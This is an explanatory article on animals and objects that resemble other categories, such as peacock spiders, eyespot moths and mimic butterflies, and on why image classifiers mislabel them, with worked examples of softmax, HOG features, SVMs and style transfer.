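# Natural look-alikes that fool image classifiers

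## What counts as a look-alike, and how a classifier reaches a label

When courting, the male Australian peacock spider *Maratus vespa* lifts his abdomen and raises flaps along its sides, creating a pattern that resembles a wasp's face. The University of Cincinnati's *Spider’s visual trickery can fool AI* reports that when biologists ran photographs of such displays through an image-recognition program, it mislabelled this species more than 20% of the time, typically as a wasp.

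The program is an image classifier, which is software that gives a picture one label from a list. The spider is a look-alike, a thing that resembles a category it does not belong to. Nobody altered the photographs to produce the error. Look-alikes occur in insect surveys, photo search and weapon-detection cameras. Classifiers' mistakes on them raise the questions of which features of a picture a classifier relies on, and whether its errors on ordinary pictures have any bearing on how well it would withstand a deliberate attack.

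### Where the resemblance comes from

Some resemblances evolved through natural selection. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* defines mimicry in terms of the animals that respond to it, called receivers, whose reactions over generations favour individuals that look more like the mimicked species. (Biologists call the mimicked species the "model", which is easy to confuse with an AI model.) The textbook case is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless or edible species gains protection by resembling a dangerous or distasteful one. A hoverfly has no sting, but its yellow and black bands resemble a wasp's, and birds that avoid wasps may leave it alone. The likeness only has to be good enough to fool the receiver. *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* therefore argues against measuring similarity alone, because the receiver's perception drives the mimic's evolution. If a classifier confuses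 hoverflies with wasps, this shows that the two share whatever features the classifier computes, but not that a bird would confuse them.

In masquerade, the animal resembles an object of no interest to the receiver, such as a twig, a leaf or a bird dropping. Unlike ordinary camouflage, masquerade works even after the receiver has seen the animal. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) describes an experiment that showed this. On a blank background, where twig-like caterpillars could not blend in, chicks that had encountered twigs before approached the caterpillars more slowly and handled them more cautiously than chicks that had not.

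Many other look-alikes arise by chance. A tree trunk or a rock can suggest a face, an effect called pareidolia, although no receiver selected for the resemblance. Two animals can also look alike by coincidence, and *Who Resembles Whom?*, a paper on tropical reef fishes, gives criteria for telling this from mimicry. Mimicry is the better explanation if the supposed mimic's appearance changes from region to region in step with the other species, or if it has colours and habits that its near relatives lack. If the two species vary independently, that suggests coincidence. People also make look-alikes, such as toys, statues and drawings.

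One animal can fit more than one of these categories. The caterpillars of some *Hemeroplanes* moths resemble a twig from above, but when disturbed they hang from the branch and flatten their heads so that the underside looks like a snake to human observers. Huang and Caro (2023) note in *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* that this could be Batesian mimicry or a display that startles a bird before it recognizes anything, and that nobody has tested it experimentally. The evidence for the effect of even this famous look-alike is therefore mostly how it appears to people.

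### From pixels to a label

To a classifier a photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. From these it computes features, numbers that summarise something about the picture such as the direction of an edge or the presence of a striped patch. It then computes one score per label. In the simplest version, which Farhadi and Pratt (2025) work through in their lecture slides for a four-pixel image and the labels cat, dog and ship, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

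$$z = Wx + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, each row of $W$ holds the weights for one label, and $z$ is the list of scores. Training adjusts the weights until the right labels score highest on a large set of example pictures. Most modern networks end with the same weighted sum, but apply it to features instead of raw pixels.

Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people commonly read as probabilities, and the argmax rule picks the label with the largest:

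$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k \, p_k$$

Suppose a classifier knows three labels and a photograph of a wasp produces the scores below (the figures are invented).

| Label | Score $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| wasp | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.82 |
| fly | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| mantis | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.07 |

The exponentials add up to about 24.45, and 20.09 divided by 24.45 is 0.82. The classifier answers "wasp".

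When the same classifier is given the spider's abdomen, no label fits, and every score might drop by 6, to −3.0, −5.0 and −5.5. The probabilities would stay at 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An output of 82% for "wasp" therefore shows how far wasp scored above fly and mantis, not whether the picture fits any of them well. A list of labels without a "none of these" option is called a closed set, and it forces an answer on every picture. Adding a fourth label, "spider", with a score of −2.0 would change the result to 69% spider and 25% wasp.

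The closed set does not explain every error, though. *Data from: Sensory exploitation of insect face cues by courting peacock spiders* (2025), the data archive for the peacock spider study, has four labels, including the correct one, *Maratus*. The classifier's errors there were therefore real confusions rather than choices forced by a missing label.

The usual fix is to let the system decline to label a picture. *Open Horizons* (2025) states the rule as a threshold. The system computes a second number $s(x)$ that rises when a picture looks unfamiliar, answers "unknown" if $s(x)$ exceeds a limit $\tau$, and otherwise takes the argmax. A long-standing choice for $s(x)$ is the negative of the top softmax probability, so that low confidence counts as unfamiliarity. Look-alikes are hard for this scheme because a picture that resembles a listed category tends to get a confident label. The spider,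 at 82% confidence, would still be labelled if the system required only 60%. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered 2,000 photographs of things outside the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet collection, all of which a common classifier had labelled with high confidence. The photographs include *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is missing from the standard list although triceratops is on it. Insect surveys routinely face the same difficulty. *CUBE* (2026) points out that species absent from the training pictures often share wing shapes, textures and colours with species that are present, so they do not stand out.

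### Four ways of computing features

The oldest approach still in use here relies on features that people designed by hand. The spider study used the histogram of oriented gradients. The program divides the picture into small square cells, finds how steeply and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel, and tallies the directions within each cell. The combined tallies are the features, and a separate learning method, in this case a support vector machine, uses them to compute the scores. Larger cells keep less detail. The archive's scripts use cells from 11 to 57 pixels wide, with the larger ones imitating a female's view of the male from 5 centimetres instead of 1.

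A convolutional network learns its features as small filters, often three pixels by three. The first layer slides each filter across the whole picture and records how strongly each spot matches it. The next layer does the same to those records, so early filters respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns such as fur or a wheel. Near the end, the network typically averages each response over all positions, then applies the weighted sum and softmax. Averaging makes an object's position in the picture matter less. It also means a network can do well using mainly which patterns are present, with little information about how they fit together. ResNet-50, which Hendrycks and his co-authors used to choose their pictures, is a convolutional network with 50 layers.

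A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. It converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Each layer then updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights computed from the patches' contents. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer, whereas a network of small filters needs many layers to connect them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that vision transformers also got many photographs wrong that had been chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so these long-range connections do not simply eliminate "right pieces, wrong arrangement" errors.

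Models trained on paired images and text drop the fixed output layer. CLIP, the best-known early example, has one network for pictures and another for text, and each produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its input. Training on a very large number of pictures with captions pulls the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption and away from the rest. To classify a picture, the user writes a prompt for each candidate, such as "a photo of a wasp", and the program picks the prompt whose embedding points in the direction closest to the picture's, measured by cosine similarity:

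$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The text network thus does the job of the classification layer, as *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) describes for object detectors, and anyone can change the list of labels by typing. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) argues that a concept's absence from a list therefore no longer implies that the model cannot recognise it, and proposes testing the similarity between each picture and concept against a threshold specific to the model. But if the user offers only wasp, fly and mantis, the argmax still returns one of them for a spider. *TerraIncognita* (2025) attributes a closed-set bias in such models to this limited set of queries. Newer vision-language models that write free text have no list of labels unless they are given a multiple-choice question.

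### Shape and texture

Whatever the classifier's architecture, the evidence in a picture includes shape cues and texture cues. A shape cue comes from the outline and arrangement of parts, such as the tapering outline of a wasp's face with a large eye on either side. A texture cue comes from the local surface pattern, wherever on the object it occurs. Yellow and black banding is a texture cue for "wasp", and a small piece of the abdomen shows it as well as the whole insect does. A look-alike may copy one cue and not the other, so a classifier that relies on the copied cue will err where one that relies on the other would not. Researchers measure the balance between the two as shape bias. When the cues conflict, shape bias is the share of answers matching the shape, out of all answers that match either cue.

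The cues may fool animals only in combination. Wainwright, Rolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Functional and evolutionary synergy of trait components*, pinned 1,296 artificial insect wings to tree bark, each with a mealworm as bait, and varied their colour (leaf green, bark brown or blue) and outline (oval, elongated or rectangular). Wild birds with no experience of leaf-like insects took the fewest baits from green ovals. Neither greenness nor an oval outline alone gave clear protection. The statistical support for the combined effect is modest ($p = 0.043$), and colour is only a rough stand-in for texture, but the result suggests that one cue may not be enough to make a look-alike.

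### Look-alikes and adversarial examples

Writers on AI often discuss look-alikes next to adversarial examples, and the terms blur. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. In the most studied form, the attacker takes a picture $x$ that the model labels correctly and searches for a change $\delta$ that flips the label, subject to a limit on its size:

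$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

With a small enough $\varepsilon$, a person sees no difference between $x$ and $x'$. The attack works even when the true and false categories look nothing alike. A look-alike, by contrast, is an unaltered photograph in which people can see a resemblance to the false category. Selection by birds shaped the hoverfly's appearance without any classifier being involved.

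A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that somebody selected because models get it wrong. The name, from Hendrycks and his co-authors, is a little unfortunate, since the only adversarial step is the selection. These photographs may show look-alikes, but many do not. The same researchers describe a picture of an American alligator swimming, which classifiers labelled variously as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, although a person would not say that it resembles a squirrel. Conversely, a hoverfly that every classifier labels correctly is still a look-alike, but it would not enter such a collection. So a high error rate on mimics does not measure weakness against attackers, and a collection of hard photographs is not a sample of look-alikes unless somebody has checked the pictures for resemblance.

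### Two kinds of error, and a question of labels

When a classifier confuses a look-alike with the thing it resembles, the picture may lack the information needed to tell them apart. Hoverflies have two wings and wasps have four, but nobody can count them in a small or blurred photograph. A still picture doesn't record movement or smell, and it shows size only if something in the frame gives the scale. No change to the classifier can recover this missing information, so the sensible answer is "unsure".

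In the other kind of error the information is there and the model does not use it. The simplest evidence is that people succeed on the same picture. On one of their collections, in which every object does belong to a listed category, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students labelled about 90% of the photographs correctly, whereas a newly trained ResNet-50 managed about 2%. The gap overstates the general difference, because the researchers had thrown out every photograph that earlier copies of ResNet-50 got right. It does establish that most of those photographs held enough to go on. (Human failure proves less, since a machine might pick up a difference that people miss.)

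Researchers can sometimes find the unused information inside the model. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested whether CLIP could separate real animals and objects from toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. With the best pair of text prompts, CLIP was right 81% of the time. The researchers then used only the image embeddings, averaging the difference between look-alikes and real things over all categories except the one being tested. Classifying images along the resulting direction, without a prompt, was right 88% of the time. The embeddings held more information about the distinction than the prompts had used, although the 88% is probably a little high because the researchers picked the best of several cut-off values.

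Their test also depends on what a label means. Cohen and colleagues count a toy dog as a look-alike, not as a dog. The label "dog" is wrong for the toy if labels name what an object is, but right if they name what it depicts, and most people asked to name the toy would also say "dog". Robustness tests that use paintings and other artistic renditions need the second convention, because otherwise a painted dog would have no correct label. If a closed set of labels includes "dog" but nothing for toys, "dog" may be the best available answer, and scoring it as a mistake reflects a gap in the list. Cohen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using separate prompts for a real dog and for an object that looks like a dog. Mimics don't raise this problem, because a hoverfly is not a wasp under either convention.

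## Classifiers tested on animals that mimic other animals

Biologists who suspect mimicry usually start from their own impression that two animals look alike. This is weak evidence because people readily see chance likenesses, so some biologists now check their impressions with an image classifier. Three recent studies did this for spiders that may resemble wasps and mantises, moths that may resemble owls, and butterflies that may resemble other butterflies. In each study, a program stands in for the receiver, the animal that would see the mimic. How well it does this depends on the features it computes and, where it has to pick a label, on which labels are available.

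### Peacock spiders and insect faces

The peacock spider study is based on the idea that males exploit a reflex. A jumping spider that notices a distant predator freezes and watches it. Olivia Harris and Nathan Morehouse, biologists at the University of Cincinnati, suspected that a male whose display resembles a predator's face holds the female's attention this way. The resemblance may also keep him alive, since females are much larger and sometimes eat their suitors.

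In preliminary results from January 2020, *Predator-mimicking sensory exploitation in the courtship display of Maratus jumping spiders*, Harris and Morehouse compared the patterns on the males' abdomens with the faces of local predators. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into the few combinations that vary most. The displays overlapped broadly with mantis and wasp faces, compared with controls such as foliage and other insects. A trained classifier also struggled to separate the displays from the faces of native wasps, but easily told them from those of invasive wasps. Harris and Morehouse took this as a sign that the resemblance evolved among the native species, since features common to all predator faces should have caused confusion in both cases. This is the right kind of comparison for telling mimicry from coincidence, but it depends on the sample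 of wasps. If the invasive species happen to have unusual faces for wasps, they would be easy to tell from the spiders whether or not the displays evolved to mimic native wasps.

Two reports of that work give its error rate different meanings. Live Science's *You're Not Seeing Things, These Spider Butts Look Like Faces* gave an accuracy of up to 95%, and most of the mistakes were abdomens labelled as a mantis or a wasp. One species, *Maratus aquilus*, was labelled a mantis every time. A news item from the University of Cincinnati, *LiveScience* (2020), said the abdomens fooled the computer about 5% of the time. But when the error rate over all pictures is 5%, the rate on abdomens can be higher. For instance, if abdomens made up a third of the pictures and nine-tenths of the errors, the classifier would have mislabelled 13.5% of the abdomens.

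The full study, published in *Behavioral Ecology*, covers 62 species and colour forms of *Maratus*, the peacock spiders. The photographer Jürgen Otto supplied all the spider photographs. *The Bewitching Dance of Australia's Peacock Spiders* (Hawley, 2021) recounts that only seven species had names when Otto came across his first peacock spider in 2005, and the genus has grown quickly since. The researchers took pictures of fly, mantis and wasp faces from photo-sharing sites, mainly Flickr. According to *Data from*, the study's archive of pictures and code, they standardised all the images in Photoshop and prepared four versions of the collection, with a grey or a natural background, each in colour and in greyscale. The classifier had four labels: fly, mantid, *Maratus* and wasp. The code ran each version at four simulated viewing distances, for 16 conditions, and repeated every condition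 ten times. Each run produced a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true category received each label, and the researchers averaged the ten matrices for each condition.

### How the spider classifier works

The University of Cincinnati's release on the full study mentions neural networks, but the archived code uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) and a support vector machine.

To find how the brightness changes at a pixel, the program takes the brightness of the right-hand neighbour minus that of the left-hand one, $g_x$, and the brightness of the neighbour below minus that of the one above, $g_y$. Suppose a pixel on the rim of a wasp's eye has these surroundings (the figures are invented):

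| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | | 50 | |
| Middle | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Below | | 90 | |

Then $g_x = 80 - 50 = 30$ and $g_y = 90 - 50 = 40$. The strength $m$ and direction $\theta$ of the change are

$$m = \sqrt{30^2 + 40^2} = 50, \qquad \theta = \arctan\frac{40}{30} \approx 53^\circ$$

The calculation does not use the pixel's own value of 60. In the usual version of the method, the program keeps nine totals for each cell of the picture, for directions centred on 10°, 30°, 50° and so on up to 170°. It divides each pixel's strength between the two nearest centres, so this pixel adds about 42 to the total for 50° and about 8 to the total for 70°. The nine totals for all the pixels in a cell form that cell's histogram. The program then rescales the histograms in overlapping groups of neighbouring cells, usually two by two, so that a dimmer photograph of the same thing gives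 nearly the same numbers. The rescaled histograms, joined end to end, are the picture's features. They register colour only where a colour difference makes an edge, so comparing the colour and greyscale collections is a weak test of whether colour matters.

Cell size controls how precisely the features record an edge's position. The archived code uses cells 11, 22, 34 and 57 pixels wide for a male seen from 1, 2, 3 and 5 centimetres, or roughly 11 pixels per centimetre. Cell width grows with distance because a light receptor covers a fixed angle, so the patch of abdomen in front of it widens in proportion to distance. For a picture 228 pixels square (again an invented figure), the smallest cells would give 12,996 numbers and the largest 324. Large cells imitate a distant eye imperfectly because they still count fine edges, losing only their exact positions, whereas real distance removes those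 edges.

A support vector machine learns to separate two groups with a boundary that stays as far as possible from both. It treats each picture's features as a point $x_i$, marks one group with $y_i = +1$ and the other with $y_i = -1$, and looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that solve

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

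The gap between the groups is $2/\|w\|$ wide, so smaller weights give a wider gap. The term $\xi_i$ measures how far picture $i$ falls past its own group's edge of the gap, and $C$ sets the penalty for this. Only the pictures on or past their group's edge, called support vectors, affect where the boundary runs.

A simplified example uses two features instead of thousands, with one spider at (1, 1) and one wasp at (3, 3). The solution is $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -2$, which gives the spider a score of −1 and the wasp +1. The gap is 2.83 wide, the same as the distance between the two points. A new display at (2.5, 2) scores 0.25, which puts it just on the wasp side. For four labels, a program combines several such boundaries into one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. The scores indicate relative fit and are not probabilities.

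*Using comprehensive machine-learning models to classify complex morphological characters* applied the same two methods to close-ups of the abdomens of 99 *Toxeus* jumping spiders, which mimic unpalatable ants, to tell three forms apart by body texture. HOG features can therefore capture surface pattern as well as outline, so either could cause an error on a peacock spider.

### Which displays the classifier got wrong

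According to the abstract in *Data from*, the classifier consistently gave 13 of the 62 species and forms an insect label at rates of 20% or more. According to the University of Cincinnati release, the program had an error rate of nearly 12% across all 62 and identified 13 species correctly every time. Both statements could be true, though the repeated 13 looks like a mistake, as if someone had attached the number to the wrong group. Counting every species equally, the overall error rate would be about 12% if 13 species had no errors, 36 averaged 8%, and the other 13 averaged about 35%. Neither document repeats the other's claim, so the number of species with a perfect record remains uncertain. The abstract is the better source for the frequent errors because the researchers wrote it and their argument depends on that figure.

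The researchers also found that males may be more likely to pass for insects in the first stage of courtship, when they are farthest away and the female watches through her lateral eyes, which register only green. As the male approaches, her colour-sensitive front eyes take over, and he typically raises his front legs, framing the display and hiding some of its more wasp-like features. Morehouse suggests that males gain from breaking the illusion, since a female who stayed frightened would flee or attack. The distance result fits this account, but almost any two categories are harder to separate when their features are coarser. Errors on displays would support the courtship hypothesis if they rose faster with distance than confusions between, say, flies and wasps.

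The list of labels limits the study more seriously. Three of the four labels name insect faces, so any mislabelled display had to be labelled an insect face. The 20% is therefore not evidence that displays look more like faces than like flowers or beetles. The classifier's choice of wrong label is more informative, because *Maratus vespa* typically came out as a wasp although fly and mantid were also available. A fifth label for one of the controls in the preliminary analysis, such as foliage, would have made the errors much easier to interpret.

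On the other hand, having one photographer for all the spiders probably made the hypothesis harder to confirm. Any consistency in his lighting or focus that survived the editing would have helped the classifier recognise a spider, but it still made these errors.

Females may also favour bold patterns for reasons unrelated to wasps. *A Comparison of Image Statistics of Peacock Jumping Spider Colour Patterns* cites work by Girard and colleagues on *Maratus volans*, in which the contrast of a male's pattern and the length of his display influenced his mating success. Selection for contrast on a symmetrical abdomen could produce a face-like pattern by accident.

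### Moth eyespots and owl eyes

Moths of the genus *Automeris* cover their hindwings at rest and expose them when disturbed. The hindwings of most species have a pair of large eyespots, each with several rings and a pale fleck that resembles light reflected from an eye. Skojec, Godfrey and colleagues (2026), in *Eyespots in Automeris Moths Mimic Sympatric Owl Species*, tested whether these spots resemble the eyes of owls living in the same regions. Owls hunt the small birds, rodents and reptiles that eat the moths, so an animal that mistook the spots for an owl's eyes would have good reason to retreat.

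The rival hypothesis is that eyespots work because they are conspicuous. Any large, high-contrast mark might startle a predator, whether or not it looks like an eye. The earlier experiments that Skojec and colleagues review gave mixed results. In some, artificial prey survived better when its markings had higher contrast, but not when they looked more like eyes. In another, songbirds recoiled more from owl faces with eyes than from owl faces without. Both hypotheses could be true, for different predators or moths.

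The photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where the public posts sightings of wildlife. Museum specimens were unsuitable because owls' eyes lose their colour in collections or curators replace them with glass. The researchers outlined the owls' faces in 598 pictures and the moths' wings in 585 by hand, then trained a network to cut out the same regions from the remaining photographs. A second network, trained on examples that people had sorted, kept only cut-outs showing both of an owl's eyes or a moth's intact, forward-facing wings, which left 4,081 owls and 1,233 moths. This selection favours the view in which the two look most alike, and cropping removes much of what would identify a moth, such as its antennae or the leaf it sits on.

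The classifiers then had to choose between "moth" and "owl". Skojec and colleagues built six small convolutional networks with 4, 16 or 32 filters. Half of them also had a hidden layer of four nodes between the filters and the output. The researchers trained each network ten times on 1,914 pictures and tested it on 1,030 others. They report that the networks they call the most complex classified 60% of the *Automeris* pictures as owls. As a control, they used 699 pictures of the hindwings of the imperial moth, *Eacles imperialis*, which has no eyespots. The networks separated these from owls with a median accuracy of 87.5%.

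The 60% is harder to interpret than it looks, because with two labels a coin toss would turn half the moths into owls. Skojec and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the errors, and its coefficients give the expected share of moths labelled "owl" in every condition. For 32 filters, no hidden layer and training without imperial moths, the relevant coefficients are 0.262, 0.046, −0.216 and 0.316. They add up to 0.408, and

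$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.408}} \approx 0.60$$

The same calculation for all twelve conditions gives these shares:

| Filters | Hidden layer | *Automeris* alone | With imperial moths in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 51% | 57% |
| 16 | no | 57% | 58% |
| 32 | no | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | yes | 57% | 45% |
| 16 | yes | 54% | 51% |
| 32 | yes | 51% | 54% |

Every figure is close to what guessing would produce. Eyespots may well resemble owl eyes, but a competent classifier should beat a coin toss even if the two were identical, because an owl's face has a beak and feathers and a moth's wing does not. These networks apparently learned very little about the difference. The mix of pictures might account for the excess over 50%. The regression's standard errors correspond to about 374 moths in each run, which would leave about 656 owls among the 1,030 test pictures. A network that had learned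 only that proportion, and guessed accordingly, would call 64% of the moths owls.

The control partly answers this objection, because it suggests that small networks of this kind can learn to tell some moths from owls. How well they do so again depends on the mix of images, since with all 4,081 owls included, a network that labelled everything "owl" would be right 85% of the time. But the control can't distinguish mimicry from conspicuousness. The imperial moth has no eyespots, so it lacks both the bold mark and the likeness to an eye, and both hypotheses predict that it will be easier to tell from an owl. A better control would be a moth with equally bold squares or bars, or the same *Automeris* pictures with the eyespots redrawn as squares or bars.

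Skojec and colleagues also made saliency maps to find which parts of a picture caused the confusion. A saliency map usually shows which regions pushed the output towards a particular label. Theirs shows which regions contributed to uncertainty. The network's output $p$ runs from 0 for a certain moth to 1 for a certain owl, and the measure of uncertainty is the Shannon entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

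The entropy peaks at 1 bit when $p = 0.5$, and drops to 0.47 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.08 at $p = 0.99$. The program traces it back to the last layer of filters and colours the areas of the picture that contain the most influential features. The maps highlighted the rings and the glimmer on moths, and the eyes, the rings around them and the beak on owls.

The mimicry hypothesis predicts confusion there, but that is also where the boldest edges are, and simple filters respond to bold edges whatever they belong to. The maps also show uncertainty better than high-confidence mistakes, because when a network labels a moth "owl" with 99% confidence, its prediction has almost no entropy.

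The study's better evidence for mimicry comes from geography. The researchers mapped the ranges of 62 *Automeris* and 76 owl species and used a separate program to turn the pictures into embeddings. Moths and owls whose ranges overlapped more had somewhat closer embeddings ($r = -0.22$, $p < 0.0001$), which we would have no reason to expect if the resemblance were a coincidence. But the relation is weak, with overlap accounting for only about 5% of the variation in embedding distance. Each species also appears in many pairs, so the evidence is less strong than the $p$-value suggests. The researchers also left out pairs with no overlap, where mimicry predicts the least resemblance, and this exclusion strengthened the correlation.

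### Butterflies, with people as a second judge

The swallowtail butterfly *Papilio bootes* varies from valley to valley in western China, and much of the variation is in the white spots on its hindwings. It tends to resemble the local butterflies of the genus *Byasa*, which are unpalatable, and this resemblance is thought to protect it from predators. In *Seeing Through the Mimicry of Papilio bootes*, Xie, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared five subspecies of *P. bootes* with 13 species of *Byasa*, first by computer and then by asking people.

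Xie and colleagues measured the similarity between butterflies directly, so their program didn't have to choose a label, as the programs in the spider and moth studies did. They photographed 260 specimens in a light box against a white background. They further trained an ImageNet-trained network on 251 butterfly pictures with SwAV, a method that clusters pictures without using labels and adjusts the network until different crops of the same picture land in the same cluster. The network turns each picture into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The researchers averaged the embeddings for each kind of butterfly and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which CLIP also uses to match pictures with prompts.

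If each embedding had only two numbers, averages of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) would have 15/25, or 0.60. The researchers drew similarity in their diagrams as bands of width $-\log(1 - S)$, where $S$ is the cosine similarity. This exaggerates differences near the top of the scale, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles the width.

For the human comparison, the researchers circulated an online questionnaire on the Chinese social network WeChat in spring 2024, asking participants to rate the similarity of pairs of butterflies on a 10-point scale. They received 1,006 responses and kept 506, rejecting the rest for inconsistent answers to control questions or contradictory ratings of near-identical pairs. Most of the remaining participants knew little about butterfly classification, which suits the purpose because a specialist might rate how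 closely related the butterflies are instead of how similar they look. The rejection of half the responses suggests that many people answered carelessly or found the pairs hard to rate.

The table lists the *Byasa* species that each method placed closest to each subspecies.

| Subspecies of *P. bootes* | Closest by computer | Closest according to people |
|---|---|---|
| *mindoni* | *latreillei*, *nevilli* | *latreillei*, *polla*, *polyeuctes* |
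| *parcesquamata* | *nevilli*, *genestieri* | *genestieri*, then *nevilli* |
| *rubicundus* | *plutonius*, *crassipes* | *polyeuctes* |
| *nigricauda* | *daemonius*, *confusus* | *polyeuctes* for spotted individuals, *plutonius* for dark ones |
| *dealbatus* | *polyeuctes*, weakly | *plutonius*, then *impediens* |

The two methods largely agree on *mindoni* and *parcesquamata*, the western subspecies with large white spots. On *rubicundus* they contradict each other, because people saw minimal likeness to *plutonius* and *crassipes*, the computer's two closest matches. (The researchers' band diagram is less stark, with substantial links from *rubicundus* to *polyeuctes* as well.) For *dealbatus*, a black subspecies from the Qinling Mountains, the computer's one notable match was *polyeuctes*, to which people saw almost no resemblance. (For *nigricauda*, the researchers describe the computer's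 closest matches for the subspecies as a whole, although one of their diagrams separates its two forms.)

Averaging may explain part of this. *Byasa polyeuctes* has zero to two white spots on its hindwing, and in the Qinling region it is black. The average over 69 specimens blends these forms and matches no real butterfly, whereas people rated pictures of individual butterflies. The collection held only one specimen of *Byasa rhadinus*, so there was nothing to average. The white spots may also have affected people's ratings more than they affected the embeddings, though the study did not test that.

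The study also did not test whether birds' judgements would match the network's or those of the people who answered the questionnaire. Xie and colleagues chose human judges because, among mammals, humans have the colour vision closest to that of birds. But birds also see ultraviolet, which neither the human ratings nor the embeddings reflected. The agreement on the western subspecies is still useful, because a likeness found in both a network's features and human ratings is less likely to be an artefact of either. The researchers recommend field tests with dummy insects, which could show whether birds' responses to *rubicundus* and *dealbatus* fit the network's results or the human ratings.

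### The classifier as a stand-in for a receiver

Experiments with live jumping spiders suggest how much a receiver's features may differ from a classifier's. *Innate Pattern Recognition and Categorization in a Jumping Spider* describes experiments with *Evarcha culicivora*, which prefers to eat mosquitoes that have recently fed on blood. The spiders treated simplified, abstract figures as that prey, and showed no preference between a figure of a blood-fed *Anopheles* mosquito and a version with its parts rearranged. Moving the parts would change HOG features considerably, because they depend on which cell each edge falls in. The researchers could not try other arrangements, and *E. culicivora* is not a peacock spider. Still, a female *Maratus* might react to a few wasp-like parts in a display that a HOG classifier labels correctly every time.

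A receiver also has more at stake than a correct label. Suppose that a female's eyes give her a probability $p$ that the thing in front of her is a wasp. Freezing in front of a harmless male costs her a little, $c$, and ignoring a real wasp costs her much more, $k$. She does better to freeze whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{c + k}$$

If ignoring a wasp is 19 times as harmful as freezing needlessly, the threshold for freezing is a 5% chance that the animal is a wasp. A classifier that picks the highest-scoring label would call the same animal a spider until another label scored higher. Misclassification rates could therefore understate how often a display works. They could equally overstate it, because a live female can also use movement and vibration, which the photographs lack. So an error rate of 20% on photographs does not mean that one female in five mistakes the male for a wasp.

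Skojec and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their results as indirect measures of visual similarity, and claim relevance only to a predator's first detection of shapes and contrasts, before it decides what to do. That is a reasonable claim for filters that respond to edges, but it leaves the dispute over eyespots where it was. Suppose a far better network established beyond doubt that the spots resemble owl eyes. Birds might still be reacting to the contrast. Only experiments that vary likeness and contrast separately, with live predators, can tell these apart. (Where a classifier itself does the identifying, as in automated insect surveys, its confusions matter directly and it stands in for nobody.)

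Classifiers are more useful for choosing what to test on live animals. The program often mislabels some peacock spider displays and rarely mislabels others. If the hypothesis is right, females should freeze more often at the displays it often mislabels. Harris told Live Science in 2020 that she planned to observe courtship in the laboratory to see whether females attack males with predator-like displays less often than males of other species. When the full study came out, the University of Cincinnati still listed behavioural experiments with live females as the next step.

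## Experiments that set shape against texture

A photograph of a mimic rarely shows whether shape or texture caused a classifier's mistake, because the mimic may share both with the species it resembles. Researchers therefore make test images in which shape and texture point to different labels, or weaken one cue and keep the other. In 2018, such images seemed to show that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects mainly by texture. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disputed how the earlier experiments had measured this, and some of the newer experiments suggest that the same networks depend heavily on short stretches of outline.

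### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known test pictures come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). One has the outline of a cat and the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant. Cue-conflict images like this one combine the shape of one category with the texture of another.

The researchers made it by style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. The program runs the cat photograph through a trained convolutional network and records $C_{ik}$, the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. These numbers preserve the arrangement of the cat's parts. It also runs the elephant skin through the network, but keeps only a summary called the Gram matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over all positions:

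$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Suppose one filter responds with strengths 2, 0 and 1 at three positions, and another with 1, 3 and 0. Their entry in the matrix is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 2. If the first and third positions are swapped for both filters, the entry is still 2. The matrix therefore records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. This is roughly what texture means here.

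The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture, little by little, to reduce

$$L = \alpha \sum_{i,k} (F_{ik}-C_{ik})^2 + \beta \sum_{i,j} (G_{ij}-S_{ij})^2$$

where $F$ and $G$ belong to the new picture, $S$ is the Gram matrix of the elephant skin, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The first term pulls the picture towards the cat's layout and the second towards the elephant's surface. (Working versions add up such terms over several layers of the network.)

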